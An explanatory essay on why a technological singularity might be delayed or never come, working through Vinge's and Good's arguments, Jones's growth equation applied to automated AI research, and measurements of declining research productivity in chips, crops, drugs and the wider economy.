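# Why a technological singularity might be delayed or never arrive: diminishing returns and the limits of human designers

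## The claim that a singularity may not come, and where it began

Futurists use "technological singularity" to mean the upheaval they expect once greater-than-human intelligence exists. They usually expect it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one, faster than before. Some sceptics doubt that a machine can ever think. Others accept that machines may become very capable but doubt that this would lead to a singularity. Each improvement may be harder to design than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the ability of people, their tools and their AI systems to deal with it, the singularity will come late or never.

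The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea of a technological singularity famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He used the word loosely, to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Vinge did not mean that, and he conceded to critics in 1998 that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

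### Good's argument for an explosion

Vinge took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on it for several years. An early version appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed the date would be 1978.

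The best-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

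Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Sceptics dispute the step from "could design even better machines" to "there would be an explosion". If a machine that outdoes every human designer can build a better machine than itself, and each successor can do the same, the result is a series of ever better machines. This doesn't establish how large each gain is or how long it takes.

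Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, whether a singularity follows depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose each machine is 10 percent better than the one before, and the first redesign takes a year. If each redesign takes half as long as the previous one, infinitely many redesigns take two years in total, which is a singularity even in the mathematical sense. If each takes twice as long as the previous one, the first ten take 1,023 years.

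Believers in the explosion have noticed the same gap. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks Good's thesis is important enough to deserve formal treatment, wrote in *New report* that the key issue is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a machine improves when it uses its added intelligence to improve itself again. *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers's analysis of the argument, describes an explosion in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines "in turn". Most of the dispute is about whether that step would keep repeating, though for a long time few people questioned this. Vinge found that most audiences had more trouble accepting a machine as intelligent as a human than the leap from there to superintelligence. The philosopher Max More was an exception, who found human-level machines fairly plausible and the further leap much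 less so.

The idea that machines might build better machines, or fail to, is older than Good's papers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1948 and 1949 was studying automata, machines that can build other machines. Von Neumann thought that below a critical level of complexity, an automaton could produce only simpler automata, so the process would die out. Above that level, each automaton could produce one more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". His claim was about construction in general and gave no figure for the threshold.

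The speed of such a series depends on design difficulty and design capacity. Design difficulty is the research and engineering effort that the next improvement takes. Design capacity is the effort that humans, their tools and AI systems can supply in a given time. If the next chip takes 1,000 engineer-years and the available staff and software can supply the equivalent of 500 a year, the chip takes two years. Good's argument relies on capacity jumping once machines help with design. Sceptics reply that difficulty may rise too, and a growth equation can describe both effects.

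Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, whether or not progress then accelerates. As of December 2026, this is under way, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Researchers can therefore now try to measure whether the capacity to improve AI is growing faster than the difficulty of improving it.

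### Vinge's account of how it might fail

Vinge expected a singularity, and wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In the same essay he tried to imagine what people would see if it were never going to happen.

Vinge began with the computing power of the brain. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. A minority put the largest machines of the day within a factor of a thousand. Most accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed. In that case, Vinge reckoned, computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

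A shortfall of that size would not by itself rule out a singularity. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to make up and a factor of ten billion about 66. Vinge's pessimistic scenario also requires the doubling to stop first. He supposed it would stop in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" on which the hardware trend depended. He did not spell out the mechanism, but the reasoning seems to be that better hardware requires more complex designs, and that people can keep up only by handing more of the work to machines. At some point the remaining work requires something like human intelligence. If machines with that intelligence are still many decades away, nobody can do the work, and the trend levels off before the loop that drives Good's explosion can start.

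Vinge wrote that the resulting world would have very powerful hardware that nobody could improve. Signal processing might be superb, but no machine would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress".

Vinge thought the same might follow if either Roger Penrose or John Searle was right. Penrose, a physicist, had argued that human thought involves something that no computation can reproduce. Searle, a philosopher, had argued that a computer running a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. Penrose's view supports the scenario more than Searle's does, because if thought is partly beyond computation, machines may never be able to do some design work. A machine that understands nothing might still lay out a better chip, and today's systems write working software whether or not they understand it.

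Vinge later thought he had left out the best objection. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with comments from 2003. In one of them he wrote that even with enough raw hardware, people might be unable to organise the parts to behave in a superhuman way, because software projects would grow too large for software engineering to handle. He summed this up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. If hardware power doubled every two years for twenty years, it would grow about a thousandfold, while the maximum effectiveness of the software would rise by ten equal steps.

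Vinge suggested this law in 1998, saying that he did not claim it was true and had no measure of "effectiveness" to offer. He returned to the limits of human designers in talks in 2005 and 2007. He also proposed a test. If building large systems remained deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint, but if less predictable methods borrowed from biology began to deliver results on very powerful hardware, a singularity was more likely. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from a programmer's instructions. By Vinge's test, which he admitted was guesswork, the evidence has moved towards a singularity.

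Vinge compared the golden age in this scenario with the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), a book about the end of progress. Stent expected progress to end for different reasons. According to a review by the Caltech scientists Dickerson and Delbruck, he held that progress limits itself because it succeeds. Economic security weakens the drive to master the outside world, and parents pass less of that drive on to their children. Stent also thought the sciences were running out of deep problems, or of problems that people could afford to pursue. His remark closest to Vinge's concern was that mathematics has no natural end, but evolution may not have equipped the human brain to continue it.

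In Stent's forecast, progress stops mostly because people lose the wish to continue it, whereas in Vinge's scenario engineers lose the ability. Dickerson doubted that the wish would fade. After the invention of farming, some people were surely content to harvest a crop and rest, but the surplus also supported craftsmen, and later cities and writing. Stent's forecast is in any case weak evidence against a singularity because, as Vinge pointed out, Stent accepted that intelligence beyond the human level would be enough to overturn it.

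### Delay, slowdown and halt

"The singularity may not happen" can describe three different futures, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The first is a delay. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good and Stent, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom considered a world with ample hardware in which the software for intelligence turns out to be very hard to write. People might get around the problem by uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer. If they could not, the singularity would be delayed until somebody solved the software problem or uploading became possible. Good's whole argument could still be correct, but the singularity would come later.

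In an endless slowdown, machines keep improving, but the improvement never becomes a runaway. This would happen, for example, if successive redesigns took one year, then two, then four. People would keep getting better machines for centuries, but would wait longer for each one.

In 1993, Vinge described a halt in progress in which engineers have the best computers ever built but cannot complete the design of the next one. He used a similar idea in stories where technical progress levels off within a few hundred years and people look back on the present as the "era of failed dreams".

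Bostrom and Vinge made different forecasts from the same difficulty. Both considered a world that has nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. Bostrom expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, but thought huge design problems would prevent a singularity. Vinge also expected no singularity, but thought tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. A decade of slowing progress would fit a delay, an endless slowdown or the approach to a halt, so it could not by itself show which was under way.

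It also matters whether progress meets rising difficulty or a fixed upper limit. Fitting more components onto a chip may take more engineers every time, but more engineers, or better ones, can still do it. No number of engineers can make a signal cross the chip faster than light. Rising difficulty slows progress only if research capacity fails to keep up, while a fixed limit stops it regardless of capacity. But a fixed limit can prevent a singularity only if it lies fairly close to the human level. If the best possible machine is a million times more capable than a human, an intelligence explosion could run most of its course before reaching the limit.

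Good had considered that possibility in 1962. He suggested that machines might never be more than "fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs a large memory and a modicum of intelligence. He also suggested that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An associate editor of the book in which Good's essay appeared added a caution that does not depend on a ceiling, which is that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

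Good also suggested that a ceiling might exist only until specially bred human geniuses attacked the problem. Such a ceiling is set by the designers' ability, so better designers would raise it. The halt in Vinge's essay also comes from the engineers' limits rather than the laws of physics, and a more capable designer, if they could get one, might restart progress.

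## How rising difficulty and growing capacity set the pace

Most models of an intelligence explosion now use an equation from the economics of growth. Jones (1995) introduced it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* to correct earlier models, which implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster. That had not happened in the industrialised countries. Jones's equation allows new ideas to become harder to find as technology advances, which is close to what sceptics of the singularity expect of machine design.

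### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, for example the number of calculations a dollar buys. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, so economists tend to set λ below 1. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62 percent, and ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast.

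The exponent β (beta) stands for fishing out, the tendency of people to find the easy ideas first. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction is design capacity and the bottom is design difficulty. When β is above zero, difficulty rises, and the same staff produces smaller percentage gains, with each advance. If A doubles while L stays fixed, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.

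With β = 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to the technology level, A, every year. A rises from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 3, 4 and 5, so the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. This is the series in which ten redesigns took 1,023 years. With β = 0.5, the yearly additions grow, but each doubling still takes 41 percent longer than the last. With β above 1, the yearly additions shrink. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that in some of his papers he writes the exponent of A as φ instead of 1−β. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, and a negative φ means that they make new ones harder.

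A fixed staff therefore cannot sustain even steady exponential growth. If the number of researchers rises by n percent a year, the technology settles at a growth rate of about λn/β percent a year. With λ = 0.7, β = 1 and a research workforce growing by 3 percent a year, the technology improves by about 2.1 percent a year. In Jones's account, the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population, because the share of people doing research cannot rise for ever.

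That share could still rise a lot. Jones estimates that only one or two people in a thousand worldwide work in research, and expects many more inventors to come from China and India and from more women entering research. But growth in the research workforce has already slowed in rich countries. In the United States, the number of people employed in research grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018.

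Better training cannot indefinitely replace growth in the number of researchers. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. Once every researcher has had twenty years of education, the workforce is more productive than before, but its productivity stops rising.

According to the equation, progress eventually stops if the number of researchers keeps shrinking. For example, if a technology is improving by 2 percent a year while its research workforce falls by 1 percent a year, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, Jones's formula implies that the technology will level off at just under four times its starting level.

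### When AI systems do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let C be the amount of computing hardware and let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research work each unit of hardware can do. The supply of research labour is then

L = C · A

If someone finds an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power, every machine can run the better version at once, and the same hardware holds twice as many automated researchers. Putting C · A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

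dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had already taken this step in 1985, as had the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1999, both for AI systems that speed up the improvement of computer chips.

If C is fixed, only the software improves. When A doubles, difficulty still rises by a factor of 2^β, but capacity now rises too, by a factor of 2^λ. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, this factor is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The result is a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms alone, with hardware fixed.

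*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a small example of the same contest between difficulty and capacity without using exponents. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the requirement keeps rising by half each time, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to only eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows in the first because the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce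 only doubles.

### Returns to research

The balance between capacity and difficulty is usually expressed as a single number, the returns to research:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times the level of technology, A, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided the effort has been growing steadily. If r is 2, doubling the total effort improves the technology fourfold. If r is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple to double the technology.

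Once research is automated, r can be used to test for an explosion. On fixed hardware, each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, and a doubled workforce can support r further doublings of A. There are three cases, depending on the value of r.

- When r is below 1, each improvement adds less capacity than the next one needs. Doublings take longer and longer.
- When r is exactly 1, capacity and difficulty rise together. Every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
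- When r is above 1, each improvement more than pays for the next. Doublings get shorter, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a definite date, a mathematical singularity.

Ord and some economists instead use r for 1+λ−β, the whole exponent of A in the equation for automated research. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. Their values can otherwise differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the returns to research are 1.4 but the exponent is 1.2, so a value of r from one paper may not mean the same in another.

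### How long the doublings take

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

With β = 1, r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 2^0.3 times as long as the last, or 23 percent longer. The first five take about 12, 15, 18, 22 and 28 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 30 years.

With β = 0.5, r is 1.4. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the last, or 13 percent less time. The first five take about 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and 6.9 months. Ten doublings take just under six years, and even an endless series of them would fit into about 93 months.

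The table compares these cases with a human staff of fixed size. In every row, λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Who does the research | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 1 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Over a million years |
| Fixed human staff | 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | About 2,470 years |
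| AI on fixed hardware, r = 0.7 | 1 | 23% longer | 30 years | 273 years |
| AI on fixed hardware, r = 1 | 0.7 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| AI on fixed hardware, r = 1.4 | 0.5 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

Automation speeds up progress in every case, even when no explosion follows. The outcome is also very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the time for twenty doublings from 273 years to about seven, so a modest error in measuring β could change the forecast from slowing progress to an explosion.

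The value of r determines whether doublings get longer or shorter, but not by how much. Forethought also works through a case with r = 0.7, in which each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last instead of 23 percent. The increase is larger because Forethought ignores duplicated work, which means setting λ to 1. An r of 0.7 then requires β to be about 1.43, which widens the gap between β and λ.

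### Consequences for the sceptical argument

Diminishing returns to research do not by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often argue that they do. In the case with r = 1.4, β is well above zero and each doubling takes 41 percent more effective research than the last. Progress still accelerates, because the workforce grows more than enough to cover the extra work. To rule out an explosion on these grounds, a sceptic has to show that returns diminish fast enough to push r below 1.

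Some of the disagreement arises because "diminishing returns" can mean two things. It can mean that each further unit of research adds less to A than the last. Leaving duplication aside, that happens only when β is above 1, in which case r is below 1 and an explosion is ruled out. It can also mean that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, which happens whenever β is above zero. Evidence that a field needs ever more researchers to sustain the same percentage growth supports diminishing returns in the second sense but not, by itself, in the first.

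A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 has made a case for an endless slowdown, not for a halt, because A keeps rising for ever in the equation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the result as growth slower than exponential. In the example with r = 0.7, A eventually grows roughly as time raised to the power 3.3, so it passes any level given enough time. But this conclusion depends on the form of the equation. Ord points out that a simple power of A makes difficulty rise in the same way at every scale, so difficulty can never stop progress. A more flexible equation can easily produce a plateau if difficulty rises more steeply at high levels, for instance because systems become too complex to manage. The original equation is therefore not evidence against the kind of halt Vinge imagined.

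Growth that is slowing can also start out very fast. Forethought's case with r = 0.7 begins with a doubling time of one month, assuming a large automated workforce has just started work. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and within a year the software has improved about thirtyfold. Forethought compares this very roughly with the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes from better and more plentiful hardware. People living through that year might struggle to tell this slowing growth from the start of an explosion.

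The size of the initial jump depends on how many automated researchers the hardware can run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate this number from tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily output by the tokens used per run gives about 20 million automated researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

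Under Jones's equation, progress would be about 126 times as fast if the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.7. That figure deserves little trust because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. It also assumes that systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's. Forethought considers the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

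### Growing hardware and partial automation

The cases so far assume fixed hardware, which favours the sceptic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this assumption conservative, since computing power is likely to keep growing. If hardware grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at r/(1−r) times that of the hardware, so the doublings do not lengthen without end. With r = 0.7 and hardware that doubles every two years, the software would keep doubling about every ten months. An r below 1 therefore leads to an endless slowdown only if hardware growth also slows.

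Hardware may also grow faster because of AI. If AI systems can do the work of people, an economy can add to its workforce by spending its output on more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that models of Jones's type generally produce explosive growth once this is possible. This is because doubling the machines and workers doubles output even with the same technology, and better technology raises output further, since any number of machines and workers can use the same idea.

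Automation might not have to be complete. Jones works out a version in which machines do a share α of research tasks, people do the rest, and the economy keeps investing in more machines. Growth explodes once α reaches β. If β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of the tasks would be enough.

Jones also raises an objection to his own result. Researchers have been automating parts of their work for more than a century, with microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers, yet growth in the United States has not sped up. Perhaps growth would have slowed without those tools, but nobody can observe this. Or the remaining human tasks may matter more as machines take over the others, so that a few slow steps can hold back all of research.

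### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

When r is above 1, technology in the equation becomes infinite at a fixed date, such as month 93 in the example. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI systems approach the limits of computation and physics. Jones similarly concludes that if there is a best possible idea, the economy finds it in finite time and the technology then stops improving.

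A distant limit would still allow a long period of progress. If software can become at most a thousand times as efficient, the example with r = 1.4 could follow the predicted curve for nearly six years before reaching that limit.

Ord uses other growth curves to show that growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a fixed date. Jones's equation can't describe such growth.

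### Efficiency and intelligence

In these models, A measures how efficiently an AI system does its work, not how intelligent it is. Ord therefore prefers to call the runaway version an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the growing workforce to make the systems more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more.

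Chan and colleagues consider two ways to connect A with research labour. If A is efficiency in running a system, the connection is direct, because doubling A doubles the number of copies that can run. If A is efficiency in training, raising A produces a more capable system on the same hardware instead of more copies. In that case, the derivation works only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call a potentially questionable assumption.

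Tadepalli objects that the equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weaker researchers could always match an outstanding one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

This objection can count for or against an explosion. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, a gain in capability is worth more than the same gain in numbers, and Chan and colleagues note that the true returns would then be higher. But if AI systems become cheaper without learning to do the hardest tasks, millions of extra copies may contribute little. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single condition on r with two, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on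 the other. The efficiency of AI systems must rise fast enough to expand the automated workforce, and the share of research tasks they can do must rise fast enough that human work does not hold back research.

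## Evidence that research gets harder, and two explanations

Whether Jones's equation leads to an explosion or a slowdown depends on how quickly research gets harder as a technology advances. Economists have measured this for computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. In almost every case, the same percentage improvement takes far more research than it did a few decades ago. Economists disagree about why. The reason matters because machines could remove some sources of difficulty and not others.

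### Measuring research productivity

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. The Jones among them is Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

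Suppose ten researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and thirty years later it takes forty researchers to do the same. Research productivity has then fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. In many growth models, research productivity is assumed to stay constant, so a fixed number of researchers could improve a technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely.

Companies usually report what they spend on research rather than how many people do it. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide the spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when such graduates earn $50,000 counts as 200 effective researchers, even if it employs 120 people and spends the rest on equipment. Without this step, research would seem to become less productive every year because salaries rise. The method also allows for differences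 in talent, because if firms hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits add less to the count.

One weakness is that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Graduate pay would then rise more slowly than a good researcher's pay, and the count of researchers would be too high. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the calculations with national income per person instead of graduate pay.

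### The arithmetic of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, and find that the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18.

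If research effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity that year was 35 / 1 = 35. By 2014 it had fallen to 35 / 18, or about 1.9. This is a decline of about 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research Bloom and colleagues count. It drops to 8 when they include only the part of each firm's spending that matches its share of semiconductor patents. It rises to 352 when they include only Intel and AMD, but Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Overlooking early firms that have since disappeared would be the error most likely to exaggerate the result, and the researchers tried to avoid it by including companies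 such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

The decline in research productivity also depends on the output measure, since productivity fell only when output is measured as percentage growth. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. Per researcher, the industry added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the work, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

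Percentages are the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because what matters is whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. By that measure, the chip figures give the sceptic little support. They imply a β of about 0.2, the lowest Bloom and colleagues found in any field, and an r of about 5. If chips could do all the research on chips, and research capacity grew in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would accelerate despite the 18-fold rise in effort.

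That conclusion assumes that doubling a chip's transistor count doubles its usefulness for research. If usefulness instead rises only with the tenth root of the transistor count, it grew by about 3.5 percent a year while research effort grew by nearly 7 percent. That gives an r of about 0.5, so the same history would imply a slowdown.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in most of the other fields they examined. The table gives some of their results. The corn and soybean rows include only research on better seeds, and the heart disease row measures effort by scientific publications.

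| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold | 19 |
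| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |

The size of the fall in research productivity often depends on what counts as research. If the corn figures include work on pesticides and herbicides, the fall is 12-fold instead of 52-fold. By the same broader definition, productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year.

The medical figures depend even more on how research effort is measured. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications on the disease. Each publication of a clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. If all cancer publications count as effort, however, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. It rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can get easier for a while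 before it gets harder.

For the whole economy, research output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Of the 41-fold fall in research productivity, a factor of 23 comes from increased research effort and less than a factor of 2 from slower growth. The implied β is about 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. That is far too low for an explosion if AI research behaves like research in the economy at large, but r could be high enough if it behaves like chip research.

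Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy. This is evidence against some economists' suggestion that each product runs out of improvements but new kinds of product keep research as a whole equally productive, as when engineers exhaust steam power and turn to electricity. Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual companies on the American stock market and found research productivity falling in more than 85 percent of them, by roughly 9 or 10 percent a year on average. They acknowledge that the suggestion could still be right if the number of people inventing new kinds of product stayed constant while all the extra researchers went to improving old ones, but they think this unlikely in a growing population.

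Research productivity can fall even if good ideas are not getting scarcer. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on research that only protects their market position. Governments may also have cut the basic research that companies rely on. Either change would lower the growth that each researcher produces.

### Harder ideas or slower growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a new study by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), supports the view that growth has slowed for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. It found that American firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research. The link between a firm's patents and the growth of its output per worker has also stayed fairly steady over four decades, but the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. A firm's researchers could therefore be as inventive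 as ever while the firm grows more slowly for some other reason. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can split one invention into several applications or patent smaller advances. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence against a serious distortion, because many trivial patents should have weakened it. The finding mainly weakens the results for companies and for the whole economy, where Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from sales or growth. It matters less for the results on chips and crops, because transistor counts and bushels per acre measure the technology itself, regardless of how well it sells.

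*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review, lists at least five ways to measure research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. Publications per researcher, for instance, have risen sharply, but few people would conclude that discoveries have become easier. The same caution applies when AI tools help scientists write more papers.

### The falling yield of drug research

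In drug research, output per dollar has fallen sharply even though the tools have become far better. Jack Scannell of the University of Edinburgh reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and colleagues described the trend as a halving roughly every nine years in a 2012 paper, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They called it Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while spending grew.

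Scannell blames much of the difficulty of finding new drugs on the success of older ones. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the drug at around a tenth of the original price. These generic copies made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90 percent. A new antidepressant has to compete with good, cheap existing ones, so companies turn to conditions such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where research has long gone badly. Scannell does not think that researchers have run out of chemicals to try. The number of possible compounds is practically infinite, and many biological targets still have no drug.

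Part of the decline is therefore due to demand. Companies might still be able to discover another antidepressant as good as the old ones, but they could not make enough money from it. The shift to untreated diseases also makes the remaining work harder, because researchers understand those diseases least.

Stricter standards also explain some of the cost. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive. An approval today also requires different evidence from one in the 1960s, but the two usually count the same. Some of the extra money therefore buys safety and better evidence, which the number of approvals doesn't measure.

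Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, computer-aided design and the rapid testing of large numbers of compounds came into use or became vastly cheaper, yet these tools failed to reverse the trend. Demand and regulation do not explain why. Scannell argues that companies learned to produce more drug candidates without learning to tell which would work. They choose candidates by testing them in disease models, such as animals or cells in a dish, and for many of the remaining diseases these models are poor predictors of what will happen in patients.

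Suppose one drug candidate in a thousand works, and the disease model always passes it. If the model also passes 1 percent of the useless candidates, about one in eleven of the drugs that reach patients will work. If it passes 10 percent, only about one in a hundred will. Testing a hundred times as many candidates does not improve those odds.

Better tools can still make progress easier in part of a field. Since about 2010, yearly drug approvals have roughly doubled and research productivity has recovered a little. Modern genetics lets researchers identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and build good models of those diseases. Many of these diseases are rare, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Scannell finds that genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single faulty genes matter less.

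### Fishing out

The most familiar explanation for why research gets harder is "fishing out". Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes this in chip research, where engineers found the easy improvements when the industry was young and now need more and more effort to keep the same pace.

This explanation concerns the supply of possible improvements, not the people looking for them. A chip designer from 1971 who returned today with the same ability would find the easy improvements already made. A better designer might find some that others had missed, but would then use those up too.

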